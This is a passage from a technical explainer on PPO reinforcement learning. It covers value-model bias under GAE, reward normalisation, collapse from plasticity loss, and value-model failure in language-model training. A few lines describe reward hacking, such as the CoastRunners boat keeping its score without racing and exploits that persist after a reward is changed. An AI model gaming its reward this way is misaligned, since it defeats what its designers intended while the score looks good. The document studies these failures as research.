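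Schulman and colleagues' comparison with reward shaping also shows where the false reward comes from. GAE adds up the one-step errors, which have the form of shaped rewards, but discounts them by $\gamma\lambda$ instead of $\gamma$. This steeper discount keeps the potentials from canceling completely, so the value model's errors at later states remain in the sum. At $\lambda = 1$ the potentials at later states do cancel, so the expected policy gradient is unbiased however bad the value model is.

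That guarantee holds only if recordings run to the end of the episode. Rudin and colleagues recorded 24 steps at a time and bootstrapped from the value prediction at the last state, so any error in that prediction remains. At $\lambda = 1$, the error enters the first action's advantage with a weight of $0.99^{24} \approx 0.79$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, its weight is only about 0.24, but errors at the states in between also count. With short recordings, raising $\lambda$ therefore makes the advantage depend less on the predictions in between and more on the last one.

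### When do fresh data correct the error?

PPO refits the value model after every batch, so an error lasts only if the training targets share it. Many implementations use the old prediction plus the GAE advantage as the target, as *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes:

$$V_t^{\text{targ}} = V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \hat{A}_t$$

The target is the old prediction plus the advantage. The old prediction contains $+b(s_t)$ and the advantage contains $-b(s_t)$, so a state's own error cancels out of its target. In the robot-arm example at $\lambda = 0.95$, the second state's target after a successful attempt is 0.99 whether the model predicted 0.6 ($0.6 + 0.39$) or 0.9 ($0.9 + 0.09$). If the later predictions are right, the targets from successes and failures average to the true value of 0.6, and the overrated state's predicted value comes back down.

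When the value model overrates a state, the error tends to get corrected. The false reward makes the policy visit the state more often, and each visit gives the value model a training target that doesn't include that state's own error. Underrated states don't get this correction, because the policy learns to avoid them and so collects little new data about them. A good route can therefore stay undervalued for as long as the policy rarely tries it.

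The value model also corrects its errors slowly when neighbouring states have similar errors. Suppose it overrates every state by the same amount, far from any episode ending, and the policy stays fixed. At $\lambda = 0$, the new targets still contain 99% of the error, so ten rounds of perfect fitting would leave 90% of it. At $\lambda = 0.95$, ten rounds would leave about 16%. With complete episodes and $\lambda = 1$, a single perfect fit would remove it all. Some implementations therefore use separate values of $\lambda$ for the value model and the policy, which *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) calls decoupled GAE. The value model typically trains on full returns, as at $\lambda = 1$, while the policy can keep a lower $\lambda$ to limit noise.

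More data doesn't help if the value network's inputs lack something that affects the return, as with the hidden time limits in the previous section.

Finally, the correct value changes whenever the policy does. Su and colleagues treat value learning as tracking a moving target. Policy updates shift the target, the value model lags behind, and the lag biases the next policy update. They prove that both errors stay bounded if this feedback is weak enough. At $\lambda = 1$, the part of the feedback that runs through biased advantages disappears. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so training won't necessarily fail if they are violated. The proof also assumes that the value model can represent the true values exactly, which they don't claim for neural networks in general.

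### How accurate are value models in practice?

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested the value models that PPO and TRPO learn on standard simulated walking tasks. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, predictions for held-out states were close to the GAE-based targets used in training but differed from the true values by about 50%. Those targets contain the model's own earlier predictions, so a low value loss in a training log is weak evidence that the values are right.

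The same study measured how well each batch estimates the direction in which the policy should move. Ilyas and colleagues approximated the true gradient with ten million samples from a fixed policy. They then computed ten estimates from smaller batches and measured their cosine similarity with the true gradient, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. At around 2,000 samples, the usual batch size in such experiments at the time, the similarity was low and sometimes zero or negative. It was lower on a humanoid than on simpler robots and fell as training went on, although the policies kept improving.

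To see how much of this noise the value model removed, they repeated the measurement with three choices of prediction:

- the value model from training;
- a near-perfect one, fitted to returns from five million samples;
- zero for every state, so that the advantage is simply the return.

The near-perfect value model reduced the noise a lot. The ordinary one reduced it only slightly at 2,000 samples, but policies trained without value predictions earned almost ten times less reward.

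A value model with a 50% error can still be very useful, partly because errors at the action's own state cancel on average, so a prediction can be far off and still remove noise. For the robot that collects about 1,000 points on flat ground and 300 on stairs, a model that predicts half of each return leaves 500 and 150 points unexplained, which cuts the gap between the two terrains from 700 to 350. This crude correction applies in every batch, and small gains in accuracy can add up over hundreds of updates. Replacing advantages with full returns also gives up the noise reduction that comes from $\lambda$ below 1. Ilyas and colleagues don't settle how much each factor contributes or whether the value model does more than reduce noise.

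Besides noise, the study found that late in training on the humanoid, PPO's update often raised its objective but lowered the actual return, even with far more data. The study used small networks and batches of 2,048 steps. Rudin's batches for ANYmal are 48 times larger, so their gradients should be less noisy, but larger batches don't remove bias.

#### Later checks

*Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) applied the same gradient test to PPO, again with ten million samples as the reference. It measured the two parts of the PPO loss separately and found that the gradients were much less accurate for the policy than for the value model. The direction of each step is therefore easier to estimate for the value model than for the policy.

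In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) provide the clearest evidence that value errors limit performance. They took the ordinary policy gradient, which has no clipping and makes one policy update per batch, and changed only the number of value-model updates. It did badly with one value update per batch, but with 50 or more it matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on two harder ones, an ant and a humanoid. More value updates also shrank the gap between predicted and actual returns until it fluctuated around zero.

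Wang and colleagues also compared $\lambda = 0.95$ with $\lambda = 1$. The policy gradient in this comparison made 100 value updates per batch.

| Task | PPO, 0.95 | PPO, 1 | Policy gradient, 0.95 | Policy gradient, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,965 | 1,611 | 2,602 | 2,323 |
| Walker | 2,528 | 1,432 | 3,458 | 3,124 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,489 | 2,604 | 4,929 | 4,381 |

Removing the bias made every result worse, so on these tasks the extra noise at $\lambda = 1$ hurt more than the value model's errors at 0.95. PPO's results fell by over 40% on two tasks, while the policy gradient's fell by about 10% on each. This fits the derivation, since at $\lambda = 1$ a more accurate value model can only reduce noise. However, the two algorithms differ in other ways, and PPO's results varied widely between runs (by about 2,700 either way on HalfCheetah at 0.95).

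Wang and colleagues conclude that an accurate value model matters more than limiting the size of policy updates. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), a Google study that trained over 250,000 agents on the same kinds of robot, appears to contradict this. The ordinary policy gradient did worse than PPO on all five tasks, and the researchers called limits on policy movement crucial for learning from little data. But their policy gradient often made several passes over the same batch, and the method has no way to handle that reuse. Wang's made one policy update on each batch and used the extra passes to train only the value model. Both results can be true, because clipping makes it safer to reuse data for the policy, while the value model benefits from reuse with or without clipping.

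### Why the scale of the reward matters

Multiplying every reward by ten changes how hard the value model is to train, even though the best policy stays the same. If the model predicts 90 and the target is 100, the squared loss is 100. With rewards ten times larger, the corresponding prediction is 900, the target is 1,000, and the loss is 10,000.

If the policy and the value model share a network, PPO adds the value loss to the policy objective with a fixed weight. Making the value loss 100 times larger has the same effect as making its weight 100 times larger, and the shared layers then mostly learn to predict returns and learn little about choosing actions. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that separate networks did better on four of their five tasks. They also found no drawback to making the value network wide, while the policy network could be too wide or too narrow. On HalfCheetah,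 the best policy networks had only 16 to 32 units per layer and were paired with value networks that had 256.

Separate networks don't isolate the policy completely, because implementations often clip both networks' gradients together. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) reports that OpenAI's standard code shrinks the combined gradient whenever its length exceeds 0.5. Suppose the policy's part has length 0.3 and the value model's part has length 0.4. The combined length is 0.5, so nothing changes. If the value model's part grows to 4, the combined length is about 4.01, and the code divides both parts by about eight, even though the policy's part alone was below the limit.

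The usual optimiser, Adam, offsets some of this. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, which largely undoes any shrinkage that is the same in every update. A sudden rise in the value loss still slows the policy until Adam's averages adjust. The value model also still takes longer to learn large outputs. If each step moves the prediction by a similar amount, reaching 1,000 takes more steps than reaching 100.

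#### What normalising the advantages hides

Rescaling divides the advantages by their standard deviation, so a rare event with an extreme advantage can set the scale for all the others. Suppose a crash has an advantage of −100 and occurs in 1% of samples, while the other advantages are close to zero. The standard deviation is then $100\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 10$. If one action earns 0.1 more for speed than another, the difference after rescaling is 0.01. In a batch without crashes, where speed differences of about 0.1 cause most of the variation, the same difference would be about 1 after rescaling.

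The strength of the speed signal therefore depends on whether any of the robots crashed. Rescaling preserves the proportions within a batch, so the crash penalty remains 1,000 times the speed difference. But when a batch includes a crash, rescaling makes the push for speed very small in absolute terms, while an entropy bonus with a fixed weight keeps its full strength. The policy may learn to avoid crashes but hardly improve in speed until crashes become rare.

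Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalising advantages made little difference on their tasks. Those tasks mostly end the episode when the agent falls instead of giving a large penalty, so they are a weak test of this problem. But *Breaking Habits* (2025) reports that PPO agents with normalised advantages did badly on a task called Key2Door, in an evaluation environment that differed from the training one, and attributes this to the loss of the advantages' original scale.

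### Normalising and clipping rewards and values

Engstrom and colleagues list nine details that are in OpenAI's PPO code but barely or not at all in the original paper. Several deal with scale, and only some of these change the task.

*Reward scaling* divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. It doesn't subtract the average reward, because subtracting a constant from every step would penalize the policy for staying up, whereas dividing by a positive constant doesn't change how policies rank. The divisor drifts as the policy improves, so the same behaviour earns a slightly different reward later in training, and the value model has to adjust.

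*Value normalisation* rescales the value model's targets, not the rewards, to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The code converts the predictions back to the original scale before computing advantages, so subtracting the average is harmless here.

The evidence on value normalisation is mixed. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) found that it never hurt and often helped a lot. It was critical in a task where returns ranged from below −200 to 0. Andrychowicz and colleagues found it crucial on HalfCheetah and the humanoid, slightly useful on Hopper and the ant, and clearly harmful on Walker2d. They weren't sure why, but suspected that it changes how fast the value model fits its targets. Wang's experiments with reward scaling support that explanation. Scaling improved the policy gradient when the value model was updated one or ten times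 per batch, but made no significant difference at 100 updates. So at least part of the benefit seems to come from helping an under-trained value model fit its targets.

*Reward clipping* limits each reward to a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10, which changes the objective. It can bring back the incentive to fall described in the previous section. If the penalties for staying upright add up to 50, a fall penalty of 100 removes that incentive, but one clipped to 10 does not. Clipping at 10 also makes a crash at −100 and a stumble at −10 equally bad.

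*Value clipping* copies the rule that PPO uses for action probabilities. It replaces the squared loss with

$$\max\left[\left(V - V^{\text{targ}}\right)^2,\ \left(\operatorname{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}} - \epsilon,\, V_{\text{old}} + \epsilon) - V^{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the same number as for the probability ratio, typically 0.2. Suppose the old prediction was 50, the target is 100 and the new prediction has reached 51. The ordinary loss is $49^2 = 2{,}401$. The clipped prediction is 50.2, with a loss of $49.8^2 \approx 2{,}480$. The formula takes the larger one, which doesn't depend on the new prediction, so the sample stops pushing the value upwards even though it is still 49 too low. A limit of 0.2 is reasonable when returns are around 1 and very restrictive when they are around 100, so value clipping depends on reward scaling to work at all.

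#### What the ablations found

Engstrom and colleagues ran an *ablation*, switching components off to see which ones matter. They tried all 16 on–off combinations of value clipping, reward scaling, a special initialisation of the networks, and a learning rate that falls during training. They trained PPO on a humanoid and on Walker2d, chose the best learning rate for each combination and ran five seeds. They list reward scaling, initialisation and the falling learning rate as having significant effects, but not value clipping. PPO needed all three to reach its highest reward. They also found that such implementation details explain most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

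Andrychowicz and colleagues tested value clipping over a range of thresholds and found that it hurt performance at every one. Instead of using a grid like Engstrom's, they varied over 50 choices at random in related groups and compared the best 5% of settings for each option. They recommended leaving value clipping out, using GAE with $\lambda = 0.9$, and checking on each task whether value normalisation helps. Both studies scored policies by the tasks' own rewards on a few standard robots, so neither tested how these details affect training with a hand-written reward that contains rare, large penalties.

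### Why a new penalty can unsettle a working value model

A designer who finds an exploit often adds a penalty and continues training from the existing networks. The policy may need only a small change, but the value model's estimates are immediately wrong for every state from which the policy still goes on to use the exploit.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and the value model correctly predicts 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The designer notices that the robot always drags one foot and adds a penalty of 0.5 per step for doing so. The policy's real value immediately falls to 50, but the prediction is still 100. Each step now has a one-step error of $0.5 + 99 - 100 = -0.5$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, these errors add up to an advantage of about −8.4 for an ordinary dragging step and −7.9 for a step on which the robot lifts the foot. The useful signal is the difference of 0.5, which is much smaller than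 the offset shared by both steps. Subtracting the batch average removes most of this offset, except on steps near a fall.

Because the value model's predictions are stale, the estimated advantages make a fall look like a loss of about 92 points, when it really loses the robot about 50. Lifting the foot once saves 0.5 points, so it is worth an added fall risk of up to 1%, but the estimates make it seem worth only about half that risk. Until the value model catches up, PPO discourages the kind of experiment the robot needs to find a better gait.

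Stale value estimates can also keep reinforcing an exploit after the designer has removed its reward. If a designer deleted the healing term from the Pokémon Red reward halfway through a run, the value model would still overrate states in which a badly hurt creature is close to a Pokémon Center, because healing used to earn reward. These overestimates would keep reinforcing the actions that lead to those states. The error should fade as the policy continues to visit them and collects accurate data, but several updates may move the policy in the wrong direction first.

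A rare, large penalty can dominate the value model's loss. Suppose the model's typical error is 1 and the designer adds a penalty of 100 for crashes, which occur in 1% of samples and which the model can't foresee. Each crash sample has a squared loss of about 10,000, so crashes contribute about 100 to the average loss, while everything else contributes about 1. The value model is then trained almost entirely to predict crashes. The larger gradient can trigger the joint gradient clipping that slows the policy, and the normalised advantages for speed also shrink.

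The analysis by Su and colleagues assumes that the reward stays fixed during training, so its bounds don't cover such a change. Their tracking picture does suggest, as a precaution, freezing the policy for a few batches and refitting only the value model under the new reward. That removes the stale predictions before they can affect the policy. It doesn't restore the speed signal, which depends on the size of the new penalty relative to the other terms.

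## Why can a run collapse after long progress?

PPO can lose a skill it has already learned even if the reward and the task stay the same. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated four-legged ant for 50 million steps. The hand-written reward increased with forward movement, added 1 per step, and subtracted penalties for large actions and hard contacts. Average performance over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode and could no longer learn to walk well. Dohare and colleagues note that experiments on such robots typically end at 3 million steps, about when the decline began.

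### The data never settle

PPO's training data change as the policy changes, because the policy produces them, whereas an image classifier usually sees the same photographs throughout training. Early batches show an ant that jumps and tumbles, and later ones show an ant that runs. The value model's targets also shift with the policy, as the previous section described, and so do the advantages. An action that used to do better than the policy's average may now do worse, which turns its advantage from positive to negative.

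Repeated epochs add to the problem because they fit the networks more closely to each temporary batch. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with eight passes over each batch, split into four chunks, which makes 32 updates per batch and 160,000 over a run of 5,000 batches.

After enough of this, a network can show *loss of plasticity*, meaning it learns new targets less well than it could when it was new. Forgetting is a separate problem. Dohare and colleagues think the ant forgot a good way of walking and then couldn't relearn one because it had also lost plasticity.

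Researchers look for two symptoms inside the network, dead neurons and low feature rank. A *dead neuron* gives practically the same output in every state, so it carries almost no information about the state. A ReLU neuron, the common type, dies when its output gets stuck at zero, which also blocks the gradient that could make it active again. *Feature rank* measures the variety in the outputs of the last hidden layer, called features, which determine the action probabilities. If the layer has 64 neurons whose outputs all rise and fall in proportion, its rank is 1, and the policy chooses every action based on a single number.

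### When the policy stops telling states apart

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) tracked both symptoms while PPO trained on six Atari games and four simulated robots (an ant, a half cheetah, a humanoid and a hopper). They trained each robot with two types of neuron, giving eight robot settings. They varied the number of epochs per batch and ran each configuration with five random seeds. They defined feature rank as the number of dimensions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the features.

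| Outcome | Atari | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's feature rank fell | 5 of 6 games | 7 of 8 settings |
| Performance collapsed | 3 of 6 games | 3 of 4 robots |

More epochs made the rank fall faster and the collapse come sooner, but training collapsed at every setting if it ran long enough.

To test plasticity directly, the researchers trained each saved copy of the policy for a fixed number of steps to imitate a randomly initialised network. The error remaining after those steps was larger for copies saved later in the run, and it rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed.

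In the collapsed policies, nearly all neurons in the last hidden layer were dead. The output layer computes each action's score as a weighted sum of that layer's outputs plus a constant. If all those outputs are zero, only the constants remain, so the policy gives the same probabilities in every state. Those probabilities were close to uniform, so the agent acted almost at random.

#### Why clipping doesn't prevent this

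PPO applies clipping to each sample's probability ratio separately. This works if an update for one state has little effect on other states, but that is no longer true when few neurons are alive. Moalla and colleagues analyse the extreme case of a single live neuron.

Suppose the neuron outputs 1 in state $x$ and 2 in state $y$, and the same action has a positive advantage in both. The policy chooses between two actions, each with probability 0.5, so a ratio limit of 1.2 should stop the better action's probability at 0.6. Any change to the output weights shifts the scores twice as far in $y$ as in $x$, so the probability in $y$ reaches 0.6 first, and clipping removes that sample's gradient. But the sample from $x$ keeps changing the same weights until its own probability reaches 0.6. By then the probability in $y$ is 0.69, a ratio of 1.38.

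In the real runs, probability ratios went far outside the clipping limits around the collapse. Moalla and colleagues found no clear link between the features and the ratios while the features were still rich. The analysis therefore explains why clipping fails to stop the final collapse, but not what starts the long decline before it.

The inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons had grown steadily in every task, so the researchers added a penalty on how far an update moves them:

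$$L^{\text{PFO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \lVert \phi_{\text{new}}(s_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s_t) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the list of those inputs in state $s$. The researchers call the method Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO). On Phoenix and NameThisGame, two Atari games with severe collapses, PFO raised the feature rank, kept more neurons alive and brought the ratios closer to their limits. Performance no longer collapsed in either game. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the features' behaviour and the outcome changed too.

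#### The value model was usually not to blame

In most environments, the value model's feature rank dropped significantly only after the policy's performance had declined and rewards had become rarer. On Phoenix, the rank was still high when the policy collapsed. In these collapses, the policy network itself can no longer respond properly to different states, whereas in the previous section's failures the policy follows wrong predictions.

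Gravitar, a game with sparse rewards, was the exception because the value model's rank collapsed before the policy's. The effect of sharing layers between the two networks also depended on how often rewards came. Sharing helped on Phoenix and NameThisGame, but on Gravitar it spread the value model's collapse to the policy. When the researchers randomly hid 90% of the rewards on Phoenix, sharing became harmful there too. Frequent shaping rewards might therefore protect a shared network, even if they change the goal, but Moalla and colleagues did not test shaping.

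The finding may also be specific to PPO. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained robots with noisy sensors and motors using SAC, which learns Q-values from both old and new data. In their hardest settings, the main problem was diverging value predictions, not gradual loss of plasticity.

### Adam's two memories

Dohare and colleagues trace part of the ant's collapse to the settings of the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$. Two settings, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, determine how slowly $m$ and $v$ change. With the defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, $m$ mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and $v$ the last thousand or so.

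If gradients suddenly grow, $m$ adjusts long before $v$ does. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and then jumps to 100. Adam's step size, in multiples of the learning rate, is as follows.

| $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ | Before the jump | 1 step after | 10 steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.999 | 1 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.99, 0.99 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If Adam's two decay rates are equal, each past gradient has the same weight in both averages, so $m^2$ can't exceed $v$ and the step can't exceed the learning rate. A large new penalty in the reward could cause a sudden jump in the gradients, especially the value model's.

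Dohare and colleagues found that default Adam repeatedly made very large changes to the weights, and that setting both values to 0.99 made the changes much smaller. They also trained the ant on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps, with 100 runs per method. Setting the values equal helped a lot, but performance still declined as the friction kept changing, so Adam's settings can't be the whole explanation.

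They saw most of the networks' neurons go dormant, the feature rank fall and the weights grow. *L2 regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, largely prevented the decline, but only at a strength that left the ant walking in a mediocre way. Combining a weaker L2 penalty with *continual backpropagation*, which reinitialises a few of the least-used neurons at a time, worked better. With this combination, the ant on the unchanging floor kept improving throughout the run.

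### Steps that are too large for a narrow policy

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* that clipping also fails to limit the size of the step that takes a ratio out of range.

This matters most for policies that draw actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, as robot policies commonly do. One sample changes the mean in proportion to

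$$\hat{A}\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

For an action two standard deviations from the mean, the gradient with respect to the mean is $2\hat{A}/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, this gradient becomes ten times larger while the distribution becomes ten times narrower. Plain gradient ascent then moves the mean 100 times as far relative to the policy's width. Adam compensates for gradual growth in the gradient, but a step of fixed size still covers ten times as many standard deviations.

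Hsu and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a task where each action is a single number. The reward peaked near −0.9 and was pure noise outside the range from −1.0 to −0.8. PPO found the peak and quickly narrowed its action distribution around it, but drifted away after about ten iterations. The noisy rewards didn't indicate which way to return, and the narrow distribution was very unlikely to produce an action in the good range by chance. PPO handled the task better with a KL penalty instead of clipping, or with a Beta distribution, which covers only a bounded range of actions.

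Hsu and colleagues say that standard robot benchmarks hide this failure, partly because they have smooth rewards and software that limits actions to a suitable range. A hand-written bonus, such as one for inserting a cable, may be much less smooth. *Zero Collapse* (2026) examines failures under discontinuous rewards in REINFORCE and actor-critic methods, both related to PPO.

Grieco and colleagues connect the narrowing to loss of plasticity. They prove, under some assumptions, that as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, PPO's expected gradient grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma$ and the curvature of its objective grows like $1/\sigma^2$. When curvature is high, only small steps are safe. They then repeated the changing-friction experiment with 100 seeds and recorded $\sigma$. Reward collapsed where $\sigma$ collapsed, and L2 regularisation, which had prevented the collapse, also kept $\sigma$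 from shrinking as far.

To test whether $\sigma$ was the cause, they trained ordinary PPO but made $\sigma$ follow the path it had taken in runs with L2 regularisation. PPO then did about as well as it did with L2. In another test, they let $\sigma$ shrink as usual and reduced the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$. This avoided the collapse but didn't restore the policy's ability to adapt, and the reward stalled slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.

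### Do the explanations conflict?

In all these accounts, limits on individual action probabilities don't keep the whole network stable, but the accounts differ on what goes wrong first. On Atari, Moalla and colleagues tried either using equal Adam settings or resetting Adam's averages for every batch. Both changes raised the feature rank, but neither was enough to prevent collapse. Grieco and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of L2 on the ant to its effect on $\sigma$, which Atari policies don't have because they choose from a list of actions.

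The collapsed policies also differed in that Moalla's acted almost uniformly at random, while Grieco's had very little randomness left. The network designs may explain part of this difference. In an Atari policy, all action probabilities depend on the features, so if the features die, only the constants determine the probabilities. In Grieco's policies, $\sigma$ is a separate parameter and can stay small even if the features die.

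The mechanisms may also reinforce one another. A narrow policy produces large gradients, Adam turns a sudden rise in their size into large steps, and those steps may damage the features that clipping depends on. This sequence is a conjecture. Grieco and colleagues say there is no consensus on what causes plasticity loss and that many proposed causes have counter-examples. *AltNet* (2025) also describes the precise cause as unknown.

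### Which remedies have held up?

Equal Adam settings have had mixed results. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) trained PPO on the game Craftax with eight seeds and found no significant difference between equal and default settings. Resetting Adam completely for each batch made performance much worse, while resetting only its step counter improved it. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the relative speed of the two averages is central to stability, but that nobody has shown equal settings to be best everywhere.

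Limiting weight growth has broader support. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on a small grid game over ten rounds and changed the levels or scrambled the image between rounds. Larger weights and more dead neurons were associated with worse results. L2 regularisation, pulling the weights back towards their initial values, and shrinking the weights and adding noise all helped under every kind of change. Several remedies from other algorithms failed. Resetting the last layer never solved the problem, and *plasticity injection*, which adds a fresh output layer, did worse than no remedy.

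*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts a hard limit on the weights instead. On several simulated robots, PPO with Adam got worse over long runs, and its policy moved further in each update. With the limit, updates stayed small and performance kept improving. On other robots, PPO with Adam didn't collapse even without the limit.

Continual backpropagation's apparent lead disappeared when Grieco and colleagues retested it in 2026. Dohare and colleagues had scored policies that still drew their actions at random, so differences in $\sigma$ affected the comparison. When Grieco and colleagues turned the randomness off, as engineers often do on real robots, continual backpropagation scored 20% lower than L2 alone.

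They suggest restoring randomness when the task changes. They trained a robot arm to reach targets, then locked one of its joints and continued training. With $\sigma$ reset to its initial value, the policy adapted within about 100 batches and clearly beat policies trained without the reset. The advantage also held on a real arm with 50 targets, though they tested only one trained policy per method on it. The same reset might help after a designer edits the reward, but the experiment changed the robot, not the reward.

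### Settling too early, and reward hacking

A policy can also lose its randomness before it has found a good solution. In another test by Hsu and colleagues, PPO chose among 100 actions. About half gave no reward, about half gave a reward of around 0.5, and one gave an average reward of 1. PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in around half of the runs. Until it samples the best action, each update raises the probability of the mediocre ones it has tried, which makes the best one less likely to be sampled. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, PPO still failed in 15% of runs, while a version with a KL penalty succeeded in all 20.

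The return in such a run rises to about 0.5 and stays there, so the run never collapses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar loss of randomness in language models, which then produce identical answers. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that standard clipping does not prevent collapse in language models either.

Reward hacking differs from both failures because the policy remains good at earning the written reward. The CoastRunners boat kept its high score while failing to race. When Dohare's ant collapsed, it lost the ability to move forwards and the reward for doing so. A single run can first exploit the reward and later lose the ability to exploit it.

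## What goes wrong with value models in language-model training?

When PPO trains a language model to solve problems, each action is a *token*, a word or piece of a word. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and each action adds one more. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. In mathematics, a program then compares the final answer with the known solution and gives the last token a reward, such as 1 for a match and 0 or −1 otherwise, while all earlier tokens get no reward.

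A robot reward like Rudin's adds up many weighted terms at every step. A single reward at the end of a language model's answer has no weights to balance, and no survival bonus or effort penalty that could increase the return just because an episode is longer or shorter. Developers usually set $\gamma$ to 1, so the return from every token in an answer equals the final reward. If that reward is 1 or 0, the correct value of a state is the chance that the model will finish with the right answer. Bad updates early in training can also do more damage than in robotics, because a language model can already solve some of the problems, while a robot's policy usually begins with random weights.

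The value model has much less to learn from in language-model training than it did in training the ANYmal robot. ANYmal received a reward 50 times a second, whereas a language model may write thousands of tokens before receiving one. Within an answer, only the value model's predictions can make one token's advantage differ from another's.

### Why did answers get shorter when length earned nothing?

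In March 2025, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance published a clear early diagnosis of value-model failure, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. A checker scored only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong.

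They began with two common choices from earlier language-model training, setting $\lambda$ to 0.95 and starting the value model as a copy of a *reward model*, a network that scores complete answers. With PPO, the language model's scores fell as soon as training started, and its answers became much shorter.

The checker was unlikely to favour short answers, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages and found that they were higher for tokens nearer the start of an answer. They traced this to the reward model, which had been trained to score only the last token of each answer and gave low scores to unfinished text. When used as a value model, it therefore predicted values that were too low for early tokens and rose as the answer neared completion.

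When the only reward comes at the end, the one-step error before then is the change in the value model's prediction, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. This prediction may rise by 0.001 per token only because the text looks more complete. GAE at $\lambda = 0.95$ would then add up these rises to a false advantage of about $0.001/(1-0.95) = 0.02$ for an early token. The last few tokens would get a smaller false advantage because fewer rises follow them.

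Yuan and colleagues conclude that this bias leads the policy to write shorter answers. The effect of value errors on a walking robot suggests a more specific mechanism, in which underrating a state discourages the policy from entering it. Suppose the language model has an answer that is right 60% of the time, and 300 more tokens of checking would raise that to 80%. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, stopping now earns 0.6 on average, while checking first earns 0.8. But the value model predicts only 0.4 during the check because the text looks unfinished. At $\lambda = 0.95$, PPO's estimate of the return from starting the check depends almost entirely on those predictions, so it is about 0.4, and the policy learns to skip the check.

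### How the final reward fades

A low $\lambda$ also slows the correction of such errors, because the value model's training target weights the final reward by $\lambda^n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens between the state and the end of the response.

| Tokens before the end | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |
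| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 100% |

Part of the value model's training target comes from its own predictions for later tokens, so the outcome affects predictions for early tokens only indirectly, over many rounds of refitting. This is less of a problem for a robot that receives rewards at every step, because informative rewards are always close by.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes and called the result Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO):

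- *Value pretraining.* They froze the policy, collected its answers and trained the value model on the final rewards until its predictions settled. Only then did they start updating the policy.
- *Decoupled GAE.* They used $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets and a lower setting for the policy.

Answers no longer collapsed in length after the researchers changed the value model's starting point by pretraining it. This is good evidence that the original starting point caused the collapse. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved in one attempt. GRPO is an alternative that doesn't use a value model.

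| Length limit | Method | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| 8k tokens | PPO | 5.6 |
| 8k tokens | VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4 |
| 8k tokens | GRPO | 35.8 |
| 8k tokens | VC-PPO | 41.9 |
| 16k tokens | GRPO | 38.9 |
| 16k tokens | VC-PPO | 48.8 |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but those scores come from different length limits. At 8k tokens, the score still rises from 5.6 to 41.9. The lead over GRPO was also specific to mathematics. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 49.4 at 16k tokens.

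The run without decoupling, which scored 29.4 on AIME, probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks, since a separate test with that setting gave the same score. If so, the gap between 29.4 and 41.9 shows the harm from extra noise in the policy's advantages rather than the benefit of $\lambda = 1$ for the value model. The policy did about equally well with its $\lambda$ at 0.95 and 0.99, and worse at 0.9 (34.3).

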